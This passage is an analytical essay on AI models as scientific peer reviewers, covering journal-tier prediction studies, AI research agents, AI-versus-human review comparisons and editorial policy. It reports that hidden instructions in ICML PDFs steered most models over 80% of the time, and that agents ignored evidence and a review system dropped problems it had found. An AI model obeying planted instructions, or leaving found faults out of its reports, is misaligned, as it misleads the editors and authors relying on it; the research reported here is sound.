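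If that is right, training on even an imperfect record of past judgements should help a lot. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested this in eight fields. They sorted each field's journals into four prestige tiers and reduced recent articles to short pitches with the research question and theory but no methods or results. The models had to predict each article's tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

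In management, 11 leading models averaged 31.1% accuracy. A panel of 48 journal editors and board members got 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. Four models that the researchers trained on 4,479 other pitches, labelled with their tiers, got 55.0% to 59.2%. Across the eight fields, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Longer reasoning did not match the gain from training, since GPT-5.5 got 31.2% when it reasoned at length and 32.3% when it answered directly.

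Part of the gap comes from putting the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the management pitches in a single tier. A model that put all of them in one tier would score 25%, even if it could rank them perfectly. When three untrained models only had to pick the better of two pitches, they were right 74.0% to 78.7% of the time. Training raised GPT-4.1 from 76.0% to 84.3% on the same task.

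The trained models may also have learned which topics the journals in each tier tend to publish. That would help them guess a paper's tier without helping them judge the work. Gong and colleagues argue that untrained models would then have done well too, but an untrained model may not connect a topic with a tier until it sees examples.

The experts hardly agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to (kappa = 0.047), but the trained models predicted the tiers better than the experts did. A model can therefore predict a record produced by many other reviewers and editors, even when low agreement among experts limits how well it can match those experts.

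Training on citations also helps, but it may not be necessary. In a version of the test by Tong and colleagues with 1,000 pairs of papers, citation training raised Qwen3-30B from 69.7% to 82.7%, while GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without it. General ability can apparently make up for a lack of citation training, which counts against the idea that models can't learn this judgement without an answer key. However, all the papers dated from 2024 or earlier and, as Georgantas notes, GPT-5.4's training data ran to August 2025, so it may have known which papers became famous.

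A model trained on a past record also learns the standards of that period, which can later change. One model that Gong and colleagues trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 put about 50% too many recent pitches in the top tier. They attribute this to top journals becoming more selective since then.

### What the earlier tests suggest

Models judge soundness better when they get more help. Google's agents found many more of the proof errors in SPOT than a single call to Gemini did, and access to a research project's files helped auditors spot hidden failures. Someone could confirm each of these errors and failures, so the answers were not missing.

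The results on significance are mixed. In the study by Lu and colleagues, neither GPT-4o's nor GPT-5's significance scores clearly predicted publication, although 18 publications were too few to detect a moderate improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. NeurIPS committees agreed little with each other about impact. When Akella and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with human reviewers, which one judged better depended on whether the judgements were measured against citations or disruption.

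Models are getting better at choosing experiments, where a measured result soon provides the answer. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the leading models' compute multiplier has been doubling about every three months.

### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (June 2026) makes its main comparison between two sets of instructions for one model, GPT-5.4. One was a single paragraph. The other was the AIPR reviewing tool, which uses a rubric of about 2,200 words and then has the model check its own review and search the literature. The title suggests a direct test of whether models are too weak, but that would require giving the same instructions to models of different ability and seeing whether the better models scored higher.

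Georgantas decided in advance to call AIPR better only if the 95% interval for the difference in AUC excluded zero. The difference was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.16. With 100 papers, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so AIPR may well be somewhat better.

Georgantas concludes that models do not lack raw judgement, and that developers should work on reliability instead of a more intelligent model. But the comparison suggests that most of AIPR's accuracy comes from the underlying model, which makes the choice of model more important. A weaker model might have done much worse with the same paragraph, and a stronger one better. The experiment does not support the title. The recommendation also suits Georgantas, who runs AIPR as a business.

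The study ran AIPR on a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, mainly to check whether it could stand in for GPT-5.4. The smaller model's scores correlated with reviewers' ratings at 0.52 (interval 0.43 to 0.59) on 300 papers, and GPT-5.4's at 0.60 (0.45 to 0.71) on 100 of them. The intervals overlap widely, so we can't tell from these figures whether the stronger model was better.

Georgantas could not calculate an agreement ceiling because the study's data contained only each paper's average rating. A rough ceiling can be calculated from other estimates for ICLR. If two reviewers' ratings correlate at about 0.2, the average of four has a reliability of 0.5, which gives a ceiling of 0.71. GPT-5.4's 0.60 would be 85% of that, leaving limited room for a better model to improve. But the sample includes many orals, which raises the ceiling, so there may be more room than this suggests.

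The errors are better evidence of whether the model is weak or the answer is missing. On the 300 papers, AIPR's AUC was 0.86 where reviewers agreed more and 0.79 where they agreed less. A missing answer would produce this pattern, although the difference is modest.

AIPR also gave fairly low scores to two papers that ICLR accepted as orals, criticising their theoretical claims as overstated. Human reviewers objected to overstatement in both papers too, but one of those reviewers still gave a score of 10. The tool and the reviewers identified similar faults but weighed them differently, which is the problem Kuhn described.

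Another error looks more like a weakness in the model. AIPR gave 77 out of 100 to a rejected paper that reviewers called an "arguably trivial combination" of existing methods. Of the four qualities that AIPR scored usefully, novelty predicted decisions least well. Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.78 for rigour, although those intervals also overlap.

*TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) has a similar design and reaches a similar conclusion, that scientific judgement is the bottleneck. It ran four agent programs on the same underlying model and gave them 40 open-ended data analysis tasks. An AI judge scored all four between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, and they lost many points for not running controls or checking whether results were robust. Because all four programs used the same model, the study shows that the choice of program made little difference but can't show how much a better model would have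 helped.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) varied both the model and the agent program in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, running agents more than 25,000 times on problems such as identifying the ions in a solution. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the agent program for 1.5%. They compared only two simple programs, so a more elaborate one could still help, as Google's did with proof errors. But for problems that have an answer, the result supports the view that agents fail because the model is weak.

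### Agents that found the faults and left them in

A model may recognise what is wrong with a piece of research and still be unable to fix it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both abilities. The study used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers.

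One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to produce a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

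The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers. They gave the personality paper a 2 out of 6 and the detector paper a 1, mainly because the data were poorly chosen and the conclusions went beyond the evidence.

The agents had already received much of this criticism. Each could get reviews from outside AI reviewing tools and from a separate AI reviewer that saw only the PDF and the NeurIPS review form. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The table compares some of the authors' objections with the last of these self-reviews.

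| Paper | Author's objection | Self-review's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The five traits looked hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and made the easiest possible case |
| Personality | The measure of a trait could be circular | A fixed word list might measure topic instead of verbosity |
| Detector | A few failed attempts can't show that nothing works | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
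| Detector | The paper contributed little that was new | The result largely confirmed what people already believed |

The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They ran some of the extra experiments that reviewers asked for, and one of these overturned the personality paper's main claim. But neither agent started again with a different approach. The detector agent gave up on all six of its ideas within 14 hours and used the remaining 110 hours to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

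The AI reviewers were better at noticing faults than at judging how serious they were. They listed the worst problems next to minor ones, and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers the authors rejected outright. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

An editor needs a model to notice and weigh faults, not repair them, so the agents' failure to produce good papers is little evidence that the model would be a bad reviewer. Agents also fail to act on criticism when problems have answers, so a missing answer doesn't explain that failure. Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of runs, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. However, an AI model labelled the steps in those runs, and the agents used models older than Opus 4.8.

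Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews as the reward when they train research agents, which would give them the way to check significance that they now lack. But they point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To rule this out, someone would have to give the same AI reviewers some good papers too.

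### Graders who knew, and a sample of two

The researchers who graded the papers knew that AI had written them, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. One remarked in an aside that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", an objection that an outside reviewer could not have made. This kind of bias matters more for judgements of significance than of soundness. Whether the personality traits were worth studying is partly a matter of taste, but the objection that six failed attempts do not prove a detector impossible is valid regardless of who makes it.

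*Into the Unknown* (2026) reduces the bias by having scientists specify the conditions that a follow-up paper must meet. None of the agents' papers in that study met them. Fixing the conditions in advance stops a grader from making them stricter after seeing the result, but they still depend on the judgement of the scientist who chose them.

Two papers are also too few to show much about how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators of Kirgis and colleagues estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30%. An agent with that chance would fail on both papers 49% of the time.

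The repeated behaviour in the logs is stronger evidence than the two scores. When the researchers repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, the new agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, though it did find a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial changes. But the researchers' expectations could affect how they interpret the logs. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and one member co-wrote the original detector paper.

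### Which explanation fits soundness, and which fits significance

Weak models and missing material explain most failures on soundness. A flaw such as the storage problem in the pancreatic cancer paper is a fact that somebody could establish, even if the manuscript doesn't mention it. Better prompts, tools and access to files help models find more flaws. This conclusion is fairly firm because it rests on confirmed errors from several fields and on many models. The main exception is how much a flaw matters. Experts who agree that a sample is small may still disagree about whether it undermines the conclusion, and a better model can't settle that if they have different standards of evidence.

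For significance, the answer is probably partly missing. Reviewers agree less about impact than about overall quality, and a judge can agree well with one reference and badly with another. AIPR and the human reviewers could see the same fault and still disagree about how much it matters. A more capable model would not remove such disagreements, because they concern what people value.

There is also a good case that models are weak at judging significance. Training on citations and journal tiers helped, so these records must be partly predictable from a paper's ideas, and models without that training missed some of the patterns. GPT-5.4's result suggests that general progress may be closing the gap.

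Both cases can be right, because a significance score combines a forecast with a choice of values. Better models can improve the forecast, but the editor still has to choose the values. The lack of an answer key for training falls between these two problems. It helps explain why untrained models don't know where a field sets its thresholds, which a few thousand examples can teach them.

This conclusion about significance is much less firm than the one about soundness. To test it properly, researchers would need to run several generations of models on the same papers and compare their judgements with several references, each with its own measured ceiling. If newer models came closer to every ceiling, weak models would have been the main problem. If they agreed more with citations but less with what experts value, the editor would have to choose between those references before choosing a model.

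## Test AI reviews in use and decide what to hand over

Suppose a model reviews the pancreatic cancer paper, asks for a clearer table and one more statistical test, and recommends acceptance. The recommendation is wrong because the model overlooked the storage problem, even if the authors find the review useful and every statement in it is true.

An AI review can therefore help authors, make correct statements or recommend the right papers, and evidence that it does one of these does not show that it does the others. Most studies of AI reviews in use have measured how helpful the reviews seem, but editors depend more on correct statements and good recommendations.

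### Paid experts against Claude

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before they go to a journal. The study covers 124 manuscripts and 134 expert reviews, because ten manuscripts had two. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

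Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. It had either the experts' instructions and no tools, or a prompt written for it and access to web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

The AI reviews written with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), and the other two had no consistent winner. Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, gives average ratings of 8.7 out of 10 for the AI reviews and 6.0 for the human ones. The gap was widest for comments on sources (9.55 against 4.73) and on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95). Many experts wrote nothing about the figures. Without web search, Claude won only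 62% of the comparisons on sources.

Reviews that cover more of a paper score higher on these ratings. That is fair to the experts, who were told to be comprehensive, but an editor may learn more from one fatal flaw than from remarks on every part of a paper.

Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing who had written them, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Sina's account emphasises that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%). But if GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in all ten pairs, the 87% is just the share of the editors' judgements that favoured the AI review (26 of 30).

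The 30 judgements are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only ten pairs. Given 26 votes for the AI reviews and 80% agreement between editors, most of the editors must have preferred the AI review in nine of the ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for nine out of ten is about 56% to almost 100%.

King and Worthington tested several other explanations for the result. Claude's reviews won all 44 comparisons with human reviews of similar length. When Claude rewrote the human reviews in an AI style without changing their arguments, they still won no comparisons, and their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87. In 416 further comparisons in which Claude and GPT swapped the roles of reviewer and judge, AI reviews won more than 90%. Wording and length therefore explain little of the gap. The two models might still favour the same content in a review, and the editors' votes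 are the main evidence against that.

### Correct about the text, wrong about the science

A review can read well but misdescribe the paper. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), a summary for the news site PsyPost, reports that GPT-5.5 made its overall choices after reading only the reviews. When King and Worthington also gave it the manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

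They also split the reviews into single claims and had a model check each one against the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example if a reviewer said the paper had no robustness tests but section five reported some. The model found errors in 57 of 1,039 checks of AI claims (5.5%) and 152 of 956 checks of human claims (15.9%). People repeated 90 of the checks and agreed with the model on 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked Claude's claims as errors. The AI reviews written with web search cited 651 works with a standard identifier, and all of them existed.

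The two results describe different sets of AI reviews, since the 5.5% comes from reviews written without tools and the 132 wins come from reviews written with web search.

The check also misses errors of judgement. A reviewer who writes "a sample of 40 is too small to support this conclusion" may have the sample size right and still be wrong that it is too small. *PremiseCheck* (2026) re-examined the criticisms that scientists had rated in the study by Kim and colleagues and found that many of the "incorrect" ones were errors of judgement, not fact. This helps explain why that study found more incorrect criticisms in AI reviews than in the best-rated referee's, while King and Worthington found fewer false claims. Kim and colleagues also used older models.

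Erz (2026) relays further objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. A language model generated the areas used to compare the reviews, few of the manuscripts were qualitative, and the three editors may not have known the manuscripts' subjects. King and Worthington also disclose that they helped to create and run rapidPeer, although the result does not make the service look good.

The study is good evidence that Claude describes a manuscript more accurately than a paid expert does, and fairly good evidence that Claude's comments look more helpful. It did not measure whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews or whether an editor would have made better decisions, so it provides no evidence about using the reviews to decide which papers to publish. The human reviews were not written for that purpose either, because rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on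 whether a paper suits a particular journal.

### Other comparisons with referees

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, with conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which were AI-written. The editors preferred the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on five of seven criteria. The results may differ partly because the first study counted the points in each review while the second asked editors how good the review was, and a review can make many varied points and still be poor. The two studies may also have used models of different strength.

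A model can do well on content and badly on recommendations in the same review. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had GPT-5 review the original versions of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions. GPT-5 also raised 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised, while a single human reviewer raised 27% of those raised by the others. Much of that lead came from GPT-5 making more points, a median of 36 per review compared with 11 for people. When the number of points was held equal, GPT-5 did about as well as a person. It also covered 46% of the weaknesses classed as essential but only 12% of the minor ones.

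GPT-5 gave the rejected papers an average score of 6.4 out of 10, higher than the 5.2 that people gave the accepted ones. Its scores still correlated with the human average at 0.62, so they gave some information about how the papers ranked. The scores from the two open models in the study had no significant correlation with the human average.

### An AI review for every paper at a conference

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in real use, at the AI conference AAAI-26. All 22,977 papers in full review received one review labelled as AI-generated. The system wrote the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper.

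The model looks for problems in the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, in that order, and each stage receives the results of the earlier ones. It can run code when checking the evaluations and correctness, and search the literature when assessing significance. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revises it. People inspected a first batch of results before the rest went ahead, and checked flagged reviews at the end.

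Authors, reviewers and chairs gave 5,834 survey responses, rating statements about individual reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows how far the average rating for AI reviews differed from that for human reviews.

| Quality of the review | AI compared with human |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raises points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
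| Suggests improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggests improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Is thorough | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contains technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews AI had written. The averages also partly compare different people, because authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues found that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did, so the size of the gap between the averages depends on who responds.

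Among reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly, which fits the weak results for significance scores in the finance study.

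Every paper received an AI review, so nobody can compare AAAI's decisions with and without AI reviews. Biswas and colleagues separately tested the system on 783 errors that a model had inserted into papers from the previous year's conference.

| Type of planted error | One prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
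| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the planted significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%. Because the system sometimes found a problem and then left it out of the review, editors should keep the output of every stage. Finding these errors is a narrower skill than judging how much a paper matters, and the test did not count false alarms.

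### What the randomised experiments changed

A randomised experiment can show how AI help changes reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* summarises one at ICLR 2025, in which Thakkar and colleagues tested automated feedback on reviewers' reports. The experiment covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reports. The revised reports were longer, and assessors who did not know which reports had received feedback found them more informative. The AI commented on reviews and not on papers, so the experiment supports using a model to catch vague or careless referee reports.

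ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of AI. The conservative policy banned language models altogether. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the conservative one.

| Outcome | Conservative (1,686 papers) | Permissive (15,191 papers) |
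|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Area chairs rated reviews written under the permissive policy 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length halved that difference. The organisers also randomised 1,920 reviewers and compared reviews of the same paper under the two policies. The scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071, and the quality ratings did not differ significantly.

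The policies changed behaviour less than the rules suggest. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. A detector classed 48% of the randomised reviewers' reports as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy, a difference of only 13 percentage points. The two measures need not match, because the survey also counts uses that leave no trace in the text, such as asking for an explanation of a proof. If the permissive policy raised AI use by 13 percentage points and affected scores only through that use, the interval for the effect of AI use is about eight times as wide as the interval for the effect of the policy, or roughly half a score point in either direction. With the survey's difference of 69 percentage points, the interval would be about a tenth of a score point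 in either direction.

Equal acceptance rates also do not show that the same papers would have been accepted under both policies. Neither policy allowed a model to judge papers, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if that were allowed.

NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment to examine assistance more directly. For each paper, the conference randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work alone or with a language model, with either minimal or structured guidance on using it. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them, and the conference logs all exchanges between reviewer and model. The logs will show what reviewers asked for, information that was available only from a survey in the ICML experiment. The main outcome is again the quality of the review, not whether the conference accepted the right papers.

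### What venues allow

In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues looked up the rules for reviewers at 63 AI conferences and 48 medical journals.

| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| The venue runs its own AI reviews | 1 | 1 |

Conferences that partly allow AI mostly allow it for help with language. Of the 18 medical journals that partly allow AI use, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript, because it is confidential.

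Enforcement catches only careless offenders. ICML hid instructions in the PDFs telling language models to include two randomly chosen phrases in their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and that the conference rejected 497 papers belonging to offenders. Those reviews were about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, whereas 22.5% of reviewers in the survey admitted using AI.

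Editors therefore can't assume that referees' reports are independent of AI. Editors should ask referees which model they used and for what, and should not punish honest answers, since a ban mostly leads people to hide their AI use.

### What the editor can hand over

The evidence supports having the model make specific complaints that someone can check, and keeping people in charge of decisions that depend on the journal's values.

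| Task | Who does it | How the editor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Look for inconsistent numbers, missing information and invented references | The model, with authors answering each complaint | Staff check a random sample of complaints |
| Look for errors in proofs, statistics and code | The model, with a specialist confirming each serious flag | Planted errors, and a random sample of unflagged papers |
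| Decide which papers to read first | The model | Full review for a random sample of low-ranked papers |
| Decide whether a confirmed flaw undermines the conclusion | A specialist | A second specialist, for disputed cases |
| Decide whether the paper matters enough for the journal | The editor | A second editor who has not seen the model's score |
| Accept or reject | The editor | Appeals and later outcomes |

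Handing the first task to authors takes little effort, as with Google's Paper Assistant Tool. King and Worthington suggest that journals publish an official prompt and require authors to submit the resulting AI review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) describes their scheme, in which the editor would also run a second review from a private prompt and call in referees for hard cases. Authors can revise their drafts to suit the public prompt, so the editor should give no weight to the scores it produces.

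Turner thinks that AI could take over much of the work of helping authors, but that an accountable person should decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal. Accountability gives authors somebody who can explain the journal's standards and change them, though it does not make that person's judgement more accurate.

The editor should remove any hidden instructions from a paper before the model reads it. When ICML tested hidden instructions of its own, most models followed them more than 80% of the time. The editor should also ask for a few serious complaints instead of a full list. CMU reports that its Paper Reviewer raised 4.7 points per paper and that 95.5% of them met the standard of a benchmark based on experts' ratings. Two rival tools raised 11.1 and 18.6 points per paper, of which 59.8% and 57.6%, respectively, met the standard. The developers of Paper Reviewer ran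 this comparison themselves, but the pattern makes sense because a shorter list can leave out the weakest points.

Referees should write their reports before they see the AI review, because reading it first may make their ratings more alike. Editors would then lose the disagreement that shows which papers need a closer look. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread is consistent with the critique having influenced the ratings, though one paper is weak evidence.

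### What to log and whom to sample

For every paper, the log should record:

- the model's exact version, the prompt, the date and the text it read
- the full output, including intermediate stages and scores before rounding
- each referee's verdict before and after seeing the AI review
- whether a specialist confirmed each flag, and how serious the flaw was
- the decision, the reason for it, and whether the paper was part of a random sample

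In the earlier example, where 60 of the model's 240 flags are right, specialists would find about five flawed papers in a random sample of 100 unflagged ones. The 95% interval for the share of flawed papers is about 1.6% to 11.3%, or 12 to 86 of the 760 papers the model did not flag, so the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. If the editor samples another 100 in each of the next two rounds and the share stays at 5%, this range narrows to about 49% to 74%. The specialists should not know which papers the model flagged, or they may look harder at those.

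Editors also need to sample the low-ranked papers. Suppose an editor plans to reject the 200 papers at the bottom of the model's ranking after a brief look, and sends a random 40 of them to referees who do not know the ranking. Even if the referees recommend none of the 40, the other 160 may include good papers. Each good paper among the 200 has an 80% chance of being left out of the sample, so if there were 12, the sample would miss all of them about 6% of the time. The editor can also look up where the rejected papers eventually appeared and how they fared, as Cortes and Lawrence did for NeurIPS.

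The editor should retest the model whenever its version or the prompt changes, and at least once a year, because authors adapt. The audit by Zubeldia and colleagues is a good example to follow. For each field they used 15 papers, with four copies of each, three with planted errors and one without, so they could check for both missed errors and false alarms. Three models from different companies decided whether a review had found each error, and one of them reread the full paper in uncertain cases. The editor should keep the test papers private and replace some of them each time, because later models may be trained on them.

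Between retests, a shift in the share of flagged papers can be an early warning that the model or the submissions have changed. If the model usually flags 24% of submissions, chance would move the count in a batch of 1,000 by about 14 papers, so a rise from 240 to 300 needs an explanation. Rerunning the private test set will show whether the model has changed. If the results are the same as before, the submissions have probably changed.

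### One model for a whole field

Journals could save money by sharing one model and one set of tests, and authors would face the same checks at each of those journals. Such sharing is already starting in economics. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced a partnership with Refine.ink to add its AI assessments to their journals' submission process.

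Sharing a model also makes it harder to get unsound work published by trying one journal after another. Suppose each of three journals misses a certain flaw 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, a flawed paper sent to all three has a 78% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.6³). If all three rely on the same model and it always gives the same verdict on the same paper, the chance is 40%.

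If three journals each have a 30% chance of wrongly dismissing a good paper as unimportant, all three will dismiss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³) when they judge independently, but 30% of the time when they share a verdict. Real journals fall between these extremes, since their referees already share some tastes.

Using several models would restore only part of the lost variety. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for two human referees, and in Mueller's study eight models were worth no more than three people. King and Worthington worry that AI reviewing could narrow the perspectives in a field and give a few companies a great deal of influence over it, although they did not measure either effect.

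A shared soundness check is therefore easier to defend than a shared significance score, because a field benefits when its journals look for different kinds of work but gains little when one journal misses an error that another caught. Sharing the check is still risky, because any flaw the model misses will get past it at every journal, and authors can run the model themselves to find out which flaws it misses. Journals that share a model should each keep sending a random sample of their own unflagged papers to specialists, and should pool the results. Three journals that each sample 100 papers learn about as much in one round as a single journal does in three.
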